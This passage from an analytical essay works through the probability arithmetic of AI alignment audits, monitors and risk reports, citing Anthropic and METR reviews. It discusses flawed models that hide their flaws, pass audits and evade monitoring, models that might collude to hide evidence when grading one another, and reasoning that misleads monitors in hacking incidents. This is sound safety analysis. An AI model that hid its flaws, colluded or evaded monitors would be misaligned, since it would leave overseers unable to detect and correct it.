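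But the same ability may help a model both pass an audit and evade monitoring. Suppose that 10 of 100 flawed models are good at hiding. Nine of these pass the audit, each with a 50% chance of evading the monitors. Of the other 90, nine also pass, each with a 5% chance of evading the monitors. Across all 100 models, 18% pass the audit and the average chance of evading the monitors is 9.5%. Multiplying these gives 1.7 models in 100 that escape both checks. The actual number is about 5, because half of the flawed models that pass are good at hiding.

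Anthropic acknowledges a similar dependence in its August 2026 report. The report's first claim is that current models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, and many of its other claims would fail if this one were false (thezvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). Suppose that the first claim has a 95% chance of being true, and that the risk of a catastrophe is 0.1% if it is true and 20% if it is false. The total risk is then about 1.1%. More than nine-tenths of that comes from the 5% chance that the claim is false, so more evidence for the other claims would hardly change the total.

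Thezvi also rejects Anthropic's claim that it would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe from widespread misalignment that it had not discovered. He argues that such misalignment would already have escaped detection, so Anthropic would be unlikely to have prevented its effects. This goes too far if some safeguards, such as limits on access to a model's weights, work without detecting anything. But it is a strong objection to counting monitoring as an independent safeguard when the monitors rely on the same evidence as the audit, or when the model's own reasoning can mislead them, as in the most serious hacking incident.

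For the same reason, audits in which one model checks another may add less evidence than you would expect from their number. Anthropic used Claude models to grade much of its assessment of Opus 4.6, and considered whether the models might cooperate to hide evidence. Its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts from the most important tests, many chosen without relying on the models' scores, and found few important things the models had missed. METR recommends using several different language models for important reviews, because a single model might miss something or collude.

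### When a real flaw turns up after a clean audit

A missed native flaw also weakens the evidence from other clean audits. Starting again from a uniform prior, three catches in three give an expected detection rate of 80%. If the audit misses the next flaw, the expected rate falls to (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 67%. The probability that some other flaw is present after a clean audit then rises from 2.2% to 3.6%, even if the developer has fixed the missed one.

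In its assessment of Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low" because hacking incidents had increased its uncertainty. Without a number for each rating, outsiders can't check whether this change is the right size. In its review, METR makes the related complaint that Anthropic never said how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would count as evidence of dangerous goals.

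A developer could make its argument easier to check by publishing the inputs to its calculation. Suppose it judges the prior probability of a flaw to be 10% and gives its reasons, and its audit catches all 29 planted flaws and raises no false alarms on a large set of clean controls. If the detection rate is taken to be 90%, its lower bound, the probability of a flaw after a clean audit is 1.1%. If the developer also judges that 20% of possible flaws lie in classes that it couldn't plant or detect, the probability rises to 3.0%. Readers who think 40% is more realistic can substitute it and get 4.9%.
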